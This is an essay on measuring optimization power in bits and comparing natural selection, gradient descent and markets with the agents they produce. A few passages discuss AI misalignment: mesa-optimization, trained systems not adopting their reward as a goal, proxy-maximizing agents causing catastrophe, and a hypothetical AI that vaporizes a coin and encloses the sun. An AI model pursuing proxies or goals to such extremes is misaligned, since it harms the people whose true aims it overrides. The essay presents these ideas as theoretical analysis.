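# Comparing the optimization power of selection processes and the agents they produce

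## Selection processes, agents and the idea of a common scale

Optimization power measures how far a process pushes outcomes up a ranking from worse to better. People apply the idea to both selection processes and agents, which work very differently. A selection process, such as natural selection, improves a population or a set of numbers by keeping what scores better, without predicting consequences. An agent, such as a human engineer, chooses its actions using some representation of what they will lead to. Natural selection also produced the engineer, so one can ask which of them optimizes more, and by how much, but the question has an answer only if both can be measured on a single scale.

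### Three selection processes

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes the usual conditions for natural selection, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. If long-beaked finches raise slightly more young than short-beaked ones, and chicks inherit beak length, long beaks spread. The score is fitness, the expected reproductive success of a type relative to others in its population. Over a few billion years, natural selection has produced organisms with brains, including some that can plan.

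Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The designers choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the intended ones. At each step the algorithm calculates which small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest, and makes that change. The update is written s → s − η∇L, where s stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. After enough steps on enough data, the network can classify photographs, play a game or write prose.

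It is debatable whether gradient descent counts as selection. A commenter on the forum essay *Optimisation* objects that it has no pool of candidates and nothing that accepts some and rejects others. Arthur replies with a wider category, cumulative selection, which requires no population, only a state that varies, some states that last longer than others, and enough continuity for gains to build up. Near a good solution the slopes are small and the parameters barely move, so good states last. Arthur concedes that the slope biases the variation, but points out that dog and cattle breeders bias variation too. The concession matters, but the slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the current parameters and can't be used to predict what the network will be like ten thousand steps later.

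Market competition selects among firms and traders. Firms differ in what they sell and how they make it, and traders differ in their rules for buying and selling. Those that take in more than they spend stay and grow, while the others run out of money. Yudkowsky (2007) notes in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that a business with high returns attracts investment and soon has imitators, whereas a useful gene has to spread one birth at a time. Markets are the least clear-cut of these cases because a process with no plan of its own selects among agents, such as founders, who already have plans.

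### What "blind" means

The biologist Richard Dawkins called natural selection a blind watchmaker. *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker* quotes his description of a watchmaker that "does not see ahead, does not plan consequences, has no purpose in view". All three processes are blind in the sense that they lack foresight.

"Blind" has other senses that can cause confusion. *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2009) separates undirected, random and unjustified variation. Variation is undirected if a change is no more likely to occur because it would be useful, which is what biologists mean when they call mutation blind. It is random, in Kronfeldner's strict sense, if every change is equally likely. Biological mutation is not random in this sense, because some regions of a genome mutate faster than others and ultraviolet light raises the rate. Variation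 is unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether a given trial is worthwhile. Gradient descent lacks foresight, but its variation is directed because the loss used to score the network also shapes each change. The design of a new product is also directed, by someone's guess about what will sell, but it remains unjustified until there are sales figures.

The results of a blind process are not a matter of luck either. Cafe Hayek (2024), an economics blog, complains that critics of markets mistake unplanned order for random order. Dawkins used a toy example to show the difference, and Arthur puts numbers on a version of it. Suppose a lock has 23 wheels of 26 letters and opens on one phrase. At one random guess a second, hitting the whole phrase at once takes about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays fixed once found, even finding the letters one after another takes only about 26 guesses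 per letter, or some ten minutes in all. Unlike the lock, natural selection has no target, so the example doesn't show where evolution is heading, but it does explain how a process without foresight can reach results that chance alone never would.

*Optimisation* contrasts selection, as when bacteria evolve resistance to a drug, with the work of an agent, such as a hacker who works out a way into a secure system. It argues that an agent can keep pursuing its goal in a new situation as far as its understanding of the world allows, whereas behavior shaped by selection often fails outside the conditions that shaped it. Selection and agency are often combined. For example, AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, looks ahead through possible moves, and its training then adjusts its neural network to imitate the results of that search.

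A selection process and an agent can do the same job. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes systems that improve an artifact, such as a piece of software, over many rounds. In one design, a fixed rule picks which earlier attempts to build on. In the other, a general-purpose AI agent reads the accumulated record and decides what to try next. Anyone can run both designs on the same artifact with the same scoring and see which does better, but nobody can set up that comparison between natural selection and an engineer.

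### Feeble or clever

People have nevertheless judged which is the stronger optimizer, natural selection or the humans it produced. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay presents natural selection as a weak optimizer that works only because it has had so much time. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while evolution must usually establish one part before a second that depends on it can spread. The essay also repeats a dinner remark by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, which is not a measurement, that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years.

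The opposing slogan comes from the chemist Leslie Orgel: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." In their memoir *Leslie E. Orgel*, Dunitz and Joyce (2013) take it to mean that evolution outdoes any deliberate designer and that its course is hard to predict. They also describe a 1970 experiment that shows why a chemist might think so. Orgel and Sol Spiegelman wanted to evolve RNA that resisted ethidium bromide, a chemical that interferes with copying, so they repeatedly copied a virus's RNA in a test tube containing it. The original molecules could not replicate at a concentration of 60 micromolar. The evolved ones replicated readily at 100 micromolar, but they had also come to need the chemical to copy at their best.

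Most of this disagreement is about what to count. Yudkowsky grants that biology still does things engineers cannot, such as building a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly, but he objects to the time and number of trials evolution needs. Orgel's rule concerns only the quality of the results. The forum post *evolution is dumb and slow right* takes a third position. It accepts that evolution is dumb and slow, but denies that it is comparable to an algorithm running inside a computer, because evolution is a physical process that is not confined to code. If that is right, the usual comparison leaves out part of what evolution does.

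### Objective, baseline, bit and KL divergence

Settling any of this takes four technical terms. Suppose a box holds 1,024 paper airplanes, no two of which fly equally far.

An objective is the ordering or score that ranks outcomes from worst to best. Here it is distance flown. If it were time in the air, a different airplane might come first.

A baseline is the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold if no optimization took place. Reaching into the box without looking gives each airplane a 1 in 1,024 chance of being picked.

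*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring optimization power in bits, based on how unlikely a random choice would be to do at least as well. Each bit represents one halving of the possibilities. Picking the best of 1,024 airplanes counts as ten bits, because it takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 to one. Picking any of the top 32 counts as five bits, because only one airplane in 32 is that good.

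KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each outcome x, take the logarithm of its new probability Q(x) divided by its baseline probability P(x), then average over the new distribution:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x) / P(x))

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Someone who always picks the best of the 1,024 airplanes has moved the distribution by log₂ 1,024, which is again ten bits.

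Now suppose this person cannot see which airplane is best, so they draw one, throw it and put it back, repeat this until they have made 1,024 draws, and keep the best one seen. About 37% of the time, the best airplane is never drawn. The KL divergence is then about 8.5 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, study this procedure in language models, which can draft n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Earlier papers had treated ln n − (n − 1)/n nats as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, which is 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits, for 1,024 draws.

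The limit can be very loose, because the effort of selection (the number of draws) is a separate quantity from the distance the distribution moves. In the simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The distribution can move by at most one bit, however many draws are made, but the old formula gives about 18.5 bits for a million draws.

Distance and improvement are also different. A person who always picks the worst airplane has also moved the distribution by ten bits of KL divergence, but scores zero on Yudkowsky's measure because any random draw does at least as well. KL divergence does not depend on the objective, so it counts as optimization only when there is separate evidence that the distribution moved in the right direction.

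### What a common scale needs

Comparing a selection process and an agent on one scale requires a common objective, baseline, and unit for the resources each uses, as well as a rule for dividing credit between the process and the agent it produces.

A selection process and the agents it produces are hard to compare on a shared objective because they often have different objectives, or none at all. An engineer who has built forty bridges but has no children scores well on bridge-building and badly on fitness. Even "evolution" is not one optimizer, since, as Yudkowsky points out, fox evolution works against rabbit evolution. Sometimes no ordering exists, as when one gene variant beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. *Optimization* accepts that a process cycling through such variants is not optimizing. A commenter on the same essay observes the opposite danger,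 that with enough freedom to invent preferences, one can describe any behavior as optimizing something.

The choice of baseline can outweigh every other factor in the measurement. Picking the best of 1,024 airplanes takes ten bits of optimization, but if a friend has already thrown out the 960 worst, picking the same airplane from the remaining 64 takes only six. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which is an astronomically unlikely arrangement of its atoms but a much less surprising arrangement of finished car parts. The obvious baseline for natural selection, a genome with every letter drawn at random, is doubtful because mutation starts from a working ancestor and, as Kronfeldner stresses, some mutations are far more likely than others.

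Comparisons of optimization power should account for the resources used, because otherwise the best optimizer is usually the one that tries everything. A commenter makes this point against *Optimization*, which itself suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used. But natural selection uses generations and deaths, gradient descent uses computing time, and a firm spends money, and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

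Credit is the hardest of the four. One reader of *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* argues that if a snake earns no credit for evolving and using its rattle, an engineer earns little for evolving and using her brain. Another replies that she earns it by using the brain well. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* adds that a problem-solver's expectations are the stored results of earlier trial and error. Taken to its conclusion, that reasoning would credit natural selection with every bridge, along with a share for the engineer's teachers and the steel industry. An agent can also get credit for what a selection process produces, as when a programmer sets one up to search for a good design.

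It is not obvious which biological process corresponds to gradient descent. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) points out that natural selection shapes the brain's structure and its learning rules, whereas gradient descent is a learning rule that people chose. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to learning within one lifetime. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes broadly agrees, but notes that psychologists such as Steven Pinker give lifetime learning a smaller role.

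### A model where the comparison works

Most of these requirements can hold in a simple enough world. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes individuals who each choose one of two actions. In every generation, the environment rewards the same action for everyone, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest when its members split between the actions in the same proportions as the environment's odds. The growth it loses by splitting differently equals a KL divergence. If the odds are 80 to 20 and the lineage splits evenly, the loss is about 0.19 nats per generation.

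Three mechanisms start from the same population and face the same change in the odds. The Darwinian mechanism only selects among fixed behaviors. The Lamarckian one adds learning that offspring inherit, and the agent-directed one also generates several variants and keeps the best. Suppose the odds change from 50–50 to 80–20, learning closes half the remaining gap each generation, and the agent tries four variants on the easiest kind of problem. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, the lost growth then shrinks in the long run by about 32% per generation under the Darwinian mechanism, 75% under the Lamarckian one, and 99.6% under the agent-directed one.

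The ranking is less impressive than it looks from the figures, because it holds only if learning is effective. In this example, learning that closed less than about 18% of the gap would be slower in the long run than selection alone. By assumption, every variant moves toward the right answer, and an outside evaluator identifies the closest one. The speeds are also measured per generation, so the agent's four trials count as one, although Lo and Zhao account for extra trials in a separate calculation.

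### Why people want the comparison

Much of the interest in this comparison comes from arguments about what training will produce. Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced brains that search for plans. If gradient descent is comparable, it might produce networks that also run searches, a possibility known as mesa-optimization. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the two processes are, and in what respect.

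An agent may not pursue what its selection process favored. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, yet many people use contraception. Byrnes draws a cautious lesson from this, that a system trained on a reward need not make that reward its goal, or even know what the reward is. Byrnes adds that other examples would support the point just as well for readers who find the evolutionary one too loaded.

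How powerfully the resulting agent optimizes matters because objectives are rarely exactly right. When Lo and Zhao give their agent's evaluator the wrong target, more search only gets the agent to the wrong behavior faster, while its measured performance improves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers agents that maximize a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. It concludes that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true objective. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a proxy carrying only a few bits can still leave people better off than they are now.

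## Counting bits: how unlikely the outcome was

Yudkowsky gave the measure in full in a second 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. For an outcome x and a baseline P, add up the probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as x, take the base-two logarithm of the total, and reverse the sign:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose a hotel has eight rooms, and a guest who cares only about the view gets the room with the second-best view. If the clerk hands out keys at random, the chance of a room at least that good is 2/8, so the guest scores two bits. If the hotel instead fills its best rooms first, and a guest who says nothing has an even chance of getting one of the top two, the same result scores one bit. If the hotel keeps those two rooms for regulars, and a stranger gets one only once in 64 visits, the score is six bits.

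The worst outcome always scores zero, but an agent that does nothing can score higher. A guest who takes whatever key the clerk hands over will sometimes get the best room, worth three bits, and sometimes the worst. If the keys are handed out at random, the average score over the eight rooms is about 1.1 bits, so a score of one or two bits is not evidence of skill.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that an optimizer was at work, because chance alone reaches k bits or more at most once in 2ᵏ tries. A commenter objects that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values, which measure how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the actual outcome is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one. If any optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, a ten-bit outcome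 is evidence that there is none, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct about what to infer from a score, but the score still measures how far up the ranking an outcome lies.

Choosing the ranking after seeing the outcome also produces high scores without any optimization. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then declares that the resulting string was the coin's goal, the coin scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the bits needed to describe the goal. Attributing a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what happens by more bits than it takes to state the goal. Stating the coin's supposed goal takes about 30 bits, so attributing it saves nothing.

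### Finding the baseline

Treating all conceivable outcomes as equally likely gives absurd results. A comment on the 2023 essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a ranking with "the laws of physics hold" at the top and a vast number of ways of breaking them underneath. If every outcome counts equally, a stone lying in a field is a superb optimizer. The baseline therefore has to describe what would have happened without the optimizer.

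Another comment on that essay uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would otherwise have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits.

Some readers, including Garrett Baker, dislike a measure that depends on anyone's beliefs. Baker argues that a person who knew everything about the robot would fully expect a tidy room, so the robot would no longer count as an optimizer. The reply is that the baseline is what would happen to the room without the robot, and knowing about the robot doesn't change that. Anyone who distrusts hypothetical comparisons can set up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without. Similarly, Yudkowsky counts a program that provably plays perfect checkers as the most powerful optimizer possible for that game, even though its play is completely determined.

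The experiment works because a robot is easy to remove from a room, whereas natural selection is much harder to remove from biology. Researchers can let microbes mutate in a laboratory and choose at random which ones reproduce, but they can't rerun the history of life that way.

### The same formula in biology

Biologists were already using this formula. The biochemist Jack Szostak introduced "functional information" in 2003. The functional information of a configuration is minus the base-two logarithm of the fraction of all the system's possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as it does. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) applies the measure to letters, computer programs and molecules.

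One example is a ten-letter message reporting a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. Of the 26¹⁰ possible strings, perhaps 1,000, such as "MAINSTFIRE", would bring a fire engine to roughly the right place, which works out to about 37 bits (the paper prints 36). Another example is short RNA molecules that bind GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. Binding GTP ten times more strongly takes about ten more bits, so RNA sequences that good are about 1,000 times rarer.

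Functional information is defined only relative to a stated function. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) note that an enzyme's functional information is above zero for the reaction it speeds up and zero or close to zero for most others. They also admit that nobody can calculate functional information for most systems of interest, because that would require knowing how well every possible configuration performs.

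Random sampling can measure rarity only up to a limit set by the size of the sample. The 2007 paper tested ten million random programs at a time in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying software. A sample of that size cannot measure a rarity beyond about 23 bits. The largest pools of random RNA in test-tube experiments hold about 10¹⁶ molecules, which raises the limit to about 53 bits. A function that only one RNA sequence of 100 letters could perform would have a rarity of 200 bits. Yudkowsky likewise expects his own measure to give exact figures for very few real problems, and he offers the formula as a standard for thinking about them.

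### From outcomes to actions

Most actions can lead to more than one outcome. The simplest extension of the measure is to average the scores of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. Because the scores depend only on how the outcomes are ranked, the average can favor the worse action.

Suppose a game pays $0, $300 or $400 with equal probability. A player may instead take a sure $300 or flip a coin for $400 or nothing. The sure $300 scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. The coin flip scores 1.58 bits half the time and zero the other half, for an average of 0.79. The coin flip therefore scores higher on average, although its average payout is only $200.

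Yudkowsky suggests ranking plans instead of outcomes, by how improbably high a plan's expected value is among all possible plans. If the sure $300 and the coin flip are the only plans, and are equally likely, the sure thing scores one bit and the coin flip zero. This ranks them correctly, but the scores now depend on how one counts plans. If ten slightly different ways of flipping the coin are counted as separate plans, the sure thing's score rises to about 3.5 bits.

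It seems natural to bring in utilities, numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another. An agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximized their average. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, so adding 50 to every utility or doubling them all leaves the preferences the same. Neither change should affect a measure of optimization.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a version that meets this requirement. It measures every utility from the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If we treat dollars as utilities, the $400 prize accounts for 400/700 of the total in the game, so winning it scores 0.81 bits.

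An outcome that cannot happen should not affect the score, but this formula lets it do so if it is the worst on the list. Adding a $1 million fine that has no chance of happening makes each of the three real prizes about a million dollars better than the worst outcome. Each prize then accounts for almost exactly a third of the total, and winning $400 scores 1.58 bits. This is the same figure the plain ranking gives, so the information about utilities is lost. The essay describes the flaw as one that can push the score as low as one likes, but with its formula the score rises instead.

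John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) derives bits from utilities in another way. Imagine a code that gives short descriptions to the states of the world an agent wants and long ones to the rest. If the agent wants a house, a pile of lumber takes more bits to describe than a finished building, so building the house shortens the description. Any utility function u over a finite set of states gives such a code. Assign each state x the probability

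Q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^u over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The most efficient code for Q spends −log₂ Q(x) bits on state x, and that equals log₂ Z − u(x). Each extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit, so an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the expected length of the description.

Wentworth then splits the expected length into the world's entropy (how unpredictable it is) and its KL divergence from Q. This divergence measures how far the world still is from a target, whereas the usual comparison with a baseline measures how far it has already moved.

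The equivalence is sound, but it doesn't provide a scale. As Wentworth points out, multiplying all the utilities by a positive number gives a different code for the same preferences. For example, $400 beats $300 by one bit if the player counts winnings in hundreds of dollars, but by 100 bits if the player counts in single dollars. One commenter suggests that real systems choose somewhat noisily, and that how large a difference must be before they act on it could fix the unit, but nobody in the discussion has a way to find it.

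### Why a better formula is hard to find

In August 2023, the team behind *Towards Measures of Optimisation* took a more general approach and wrote down what any utility-based measure ought to satisfy. The score of an action may depend on the baseline, the probabilities the action leads to, and the utilities. The team wanted six things:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
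- Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- Adding the same number to all the utilities leaves the score alone.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
- If one action has higher expected utility than another, it scores higher.
- A random mixture of two actions scores the corresponding average of their scores, so a fair coin toss between them scores halfway.

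They proved that only expected utility itself, shifted and rescaled, meets all six:

OP = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline) / s

The number s is positive and may depend on the baseline and the utilities, but not on the action.

The proof starts from the rule about mixtures, which makes an action's score the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. Since an action with higher expected utility must always get a higher score, the outcome scores have to rank every gamble as the utilities do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. The requirement about unchanged expected utility fixes the zero, so only the unit can still vary.

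In the prize game, the baseline averages $233. With s set to the $400 gap between the best and worst prizes, the sure $300 scores 0.17 and the coin flip scores −0.08. These scores are sensible, but they add nothing to a comparison of average winnings. The result is an impossibility only because the team also wanted the measure to be interesting, meaning that it provides information that expected utility does not. They accept that a clever choice of s might still achieve this, and consider the theorem moderately strong evidence that one of the six requirements must be dropped.

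Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, violates three of them. Its value jumps when two outcomes become tied, it gives the passive hotel guest a score above zero, and it ranks the coin flip above the sure $300.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the rule about mixtures instead. His proposal scores an action by the smallest change from the baseline that would have done as well. The size of a change is its KL divergence, here averaged over the baseline's probabilities. Suppose the baseline makes prizes of $0, $300 and $400 equally likely. A sure $300 is a drastic change from that, but a player could have matched its average by changing the probabilities to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. That smaller change is only about 0.14 bits, so the sure $300 scores about 0.14 bits.

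Garrabrant's measure meets the other five requirements, but it cannot score a single outcome without the probabilities of the alternatives. This is a serious drawback for judging natural selection, because we can observe only one history of life.

Some people doubt that utilities belong in the measure. Alex Altair argues that an agent needs utilities to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of something good and a 60% chance of something better. Gradient descent and natural selection never make that choice; they only move things up a ranking. If Altair is right, Yudkowsky's measure is better than its replacements for comparing selection processes with agents, because it needs only a ranking, which both can have.

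### Bits are not difficulty

A reader of the 2023 work raised a more basic doubt. A measure based on how good an outcome is cannot also measure how hard the outcome was to achieve. For example, robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may be harder than finding a menial job but pay less, and it is unclear whether the robbery should then count as less optimization.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the sharpest example of a less likely outcome being easier to produce. One task is to output ten million bits such that no two neighboring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The other task is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores lower. It would score about 9,999,970 bits if there were a billion such strings, and less if there were more. A few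 lines of code can produce the constant string, but writing the song requires a composer.

Yudkowsky replies that the constant string is harder for anyone who can only submit random strings and learn whether they pass. It looks easy because people see at once that a very short program will produce it, and inventing that program takes them no noticeable effort. A mind that found singing in audio files effortless but had trouble with repetition would judge the constant string to be the harder task.

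On Yudkowsky's account, people judge impressiveness, which he wants to construct from optimization power without equating the two. They assess a problem from a baseline that already includes human intelligence, so an obvious answer seems probable and unimpressive, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. They also judge a program's results by the effort of writing it. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had to find good moves afresh in every game, but its programmers did their work once, and a human observer finds all its good moves together no more impressive than writing the program.

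This answers the objection, but it also limits what we can conclude from the measure. When people call natural selection stupid or clever, they usually mean impressiveness. Natural selection gets almost no credit for anything an engineer finds obvious if the baseline includes human intelligence, so that baseline would be a strange one for comparing natural selection with human intelligence.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but against a baseline of all possible worlds, the first press scores vastly higher. Most of that gap comes from the baseline. If the baseline is instead pressing one of the two buttons at random, the better button scores one bit and the taco button scores zero. The commenter acknowledges that a more realistic baseline would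 help, since tacos are easier to come by in Berkeley than in a desert. But estimating how likely a taco is in each place is most of what people wanted the measure to do.

The measure also doesn't account for where an agent's advantage comes from. A village idiot who happens to know the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about outcomes that Einstein could not. A brilliant AI with no connection to the outside world changes nothing, so it scores no bits. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, not as bits scored in one domain. Money is useful in many domains too, so the definition excludes the idiot mainly by requiring efficiency, which takes into account the resources used.

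The score also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Setting it correctly scores one bit. A commenter describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a structure around the sun to power endless checks that the coin is gone. Its score can't exceed one bit, because half of the baseline outcomes already satisfy its goal.

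Repetition causes a different problem, because it raises a machine's score without making the machine any better. If a machine always solves a puzzle that has eight equally likely states, only one of them solved, it scores three bits. Two runs together score six bits, since only one of the 64 possible pairs of results is as good.

The commenter who raised this problem suggests calling the total "optimization pressure exerted" and reserving "power" for the expected score of a run. The expected score can differ from the average over the observed runs. Suppose a less reliable machine stops at the second-best state in two runs out of three, averaging 2.33 bits. If it actually solves the puzzle 99.99% of the time and the three runs were unlucky, its expected score is almost three bits. The distinction between total and power also applies to natural selection, which operates on a great many species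 at once. Its total score grows with the number of species, even if its power over any one of them stays the same.

### A human and natural selection on one scale

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky treats human intelligence and natural selection as processes that both hit very small targets in a very large space. Natural selection's targets are things that copy themselves efficiently, while people's are more varied. He calls this description an approximation because neither process has fully consistent preferences.

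Suppose we have a collection of 1,024 plant varieties, including a seedless watermelon that people bred for eating and ragweed, which natural selection shaped. We rank them all by taste, then again by how many offspring they leave in the wild, and use a random draw from the collection as the baseline. With invented but plausible ranks, the scores might be as follows.

| Plant | Taste | Offspring in the wild |
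|---|---|---|
| Seedless watermelon | 1st, 10 bits | 1,000th, 0.03 bits |
| Ragweed | 900th, 0.19 bits | 1st, 10 bits |

People score higher than natural selection on taste but lower on offspring. Adding the two scores gives a near tie, but only because it weights them equally, and the measure provides no basis for choosing that weighting or any other.

Scoring each process only on its own objective favors whichever has the finer ranking. If the breeders had cared only whether a fruit was sweeter than the median, their best possible score would have been one bit, however skilled they were. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the point with two agents that differ only in their goals, one easy and the other impossible. A measure based on results will rank the one with the easy goal higher. The commenter concludes that comparisons make sense only between agents that share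 a utility function. One of the essay's defenders agrees that other comparisons can be unfair.

The baselines also differ. The baseline for a plant breeder is the same world without the breeder, while the baseline for natural selection is a world in which nothing ever evolved, including breeders. The watermelon is far more improbable in that second world than in one that already has wild melons and farmers. Much of the difference is due to natural selection, which again raises the problem of how to assign credit.

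A selection process and an agent can still be compared on a shared task. If a chemist designs an RNA molecule to bind GTP, and a test-tube experiment selects another for the same purpose, both molecules can be measured against the same baseline of random sequences. The one that binds more tightly scores more bits. A given molecule's score would be the same whether the chemist made one attempt or a thousand, and whether the experiment started with a million random molecules or 10¹⁶.

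## Counting cost: how much search the result took

A score in bits doesn't account for how many attempts the result took, so a process or agent can score higher by making more attempts. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient optimization is meant to correct for this. In *Optimization*, he recalls a senior AI researcher who proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky objects that these are resources the system uses up. He compares the proposal to counting lines of code as output, a habit that annoyed the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought programmers should count them as lines spent.

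### Dividing by resources

The simplest way to account for how much search a result took is to divide the bits of optimization by the resources used. Yudkowsky considers natural selection powerful but inefficient by that standard, and he thinks engineers, who use far less time and material, are catching up fast.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that dividing by resources makes little sense. He preferred a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky concedes that division is "very naive". He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the 80-bit mind is probably the better design.

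Random guessing takes about 2ᵏ guesses to reach k bits. If each guess takes one operation, reaching 40 bits takes about 1.1 trillion operations, so the 40-bit mind does hardly any better than guessing. Reaching 80 bits by guessing takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 600 billion times as many as the 80-bit mind uses.

Dividing bits by trials also penalizes long searches. Someone drawing paper airplanes at random needs about two draws to find one in the top half, which is half a bit per draw. Finding the best of 1,024 takes about 1,024 draws, or a hundredth of a bit per draw, even though the method is the same. Natural selection has been running far longer than any engineer's search, so a low ratio doesn't prove its method is worse.

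Yudkowsky falls back on a partial ordering, in which one process beats another if it does better with the same resources. He is confident that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would far outdo biology. He may well be right, but nobody can run that test. The ordering also can't rank two processes when one gets a better result but uses more resources. A commenter adds that some minds might gain nothing from extra resources, so two processes could swap ranks when both are given more.

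### Wheels, graduate students and generations

Yudkowsky's favorite example of something evolution rarely finds is the freely rotating wheel. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* says evolution is known to have invented it three times, including in the bacterial flagellum, which works like a propeller, and ATP synthase, a rotating molecule that makes the cell's fuel. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that such wheels are rare because natural selection can't keep a useless half-built wheel for the sake of the finished one, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel and correct its faults before building anything.

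The explanation is sound, but the count is weak evidence about efficiency because it records how often a design appeared, not how much search was needed to find it. A missing wheel is also a failure only where a wheel would have raised fitness, and a goat on a mountainside is better off with legs. People took a long time to find the wheel too. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and the oldest known wheeled vehicles are about 5,500 years old.

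Kenyon's remark about what a graduate student can do in an hour leaves out most of the work that made it possible. The student has had some twenty years of education and uses equipment and knowledge that other people produced. A commenter on *Optimization* wrote that they could perhaps build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but only a litter or a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky agrees that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, which is why he speaks of optimization processes rather than optimizers. It is fairer to compare natural selection with the whole of science. Science still looks much faster, but it has taken centuries and the work of millions of people.

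His most precise claim about speed is that a gene with a 3% fitness advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. That takes almost 22,000 years in humans, at 25 years per generation, and about 18 days in bacteria that divide every half hour. Many genes can spread at the same time, unless one depends on another.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper goes further and argues that if natural selection could make an improvement easily, engineers should find it no harder once they have made up for its head start. Foresight should keep working where random mutation gets stuck, not the reverse. A commenter on the 2007 essay suggests that mutation and selection may still find improvements that analysis would miss when tests are easy to run and the system is too complicated to understand. Yudkowsky accepts that genetic algorithms, which are programs that imitate natural selection,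 can match people at adjusting a single shape to meet dozens of criteria, but he considers them hopeless at designing anything large. His general claim can survive such cases because engineers can use genetic algorithms too, but all the trials then count as part of their search.

### The ceiling on one-shot selection

Selection without inheritance has a simple limit. Suppose a company tests n applicants and hires the best. Each applicant has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of scoring at least k bits, so on average n/2ᵏ of them will. For the company to expect at least one, 2ᵏ can be no larger than n, which means that

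k ≤ log₂ n

Testing 1,024 applicants gives ten bits of optimization, and testing ten billion, more than the number of people on Earth, gives 33.2. A lucky result can exceed these figures, but the chance of exceeding them by m bits or more is at most 1 in 2ᵐ. On average, luck adds about 0.8 bits, which brings the total for ten billion people to about 34. Wentworth also gives about 34 bits in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*.

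Wentworth considers how to find people for very hard projects. Requiring above-median math skills takes one bit of selection, and requiring above-median writing skills takes another if the two are independent. With forty such independent requirements, only one person in 1.1 trillion qualifies, and nowhere near 1.1 trillion people have ever lived; the true total is only a little over a tenth of that. Training someone in forty skills takes only about forty times as long as training them in one. Real skills are correlated, which makes selection somewhat easier, and Wentworth admits that most institutions don't know how to train people well.

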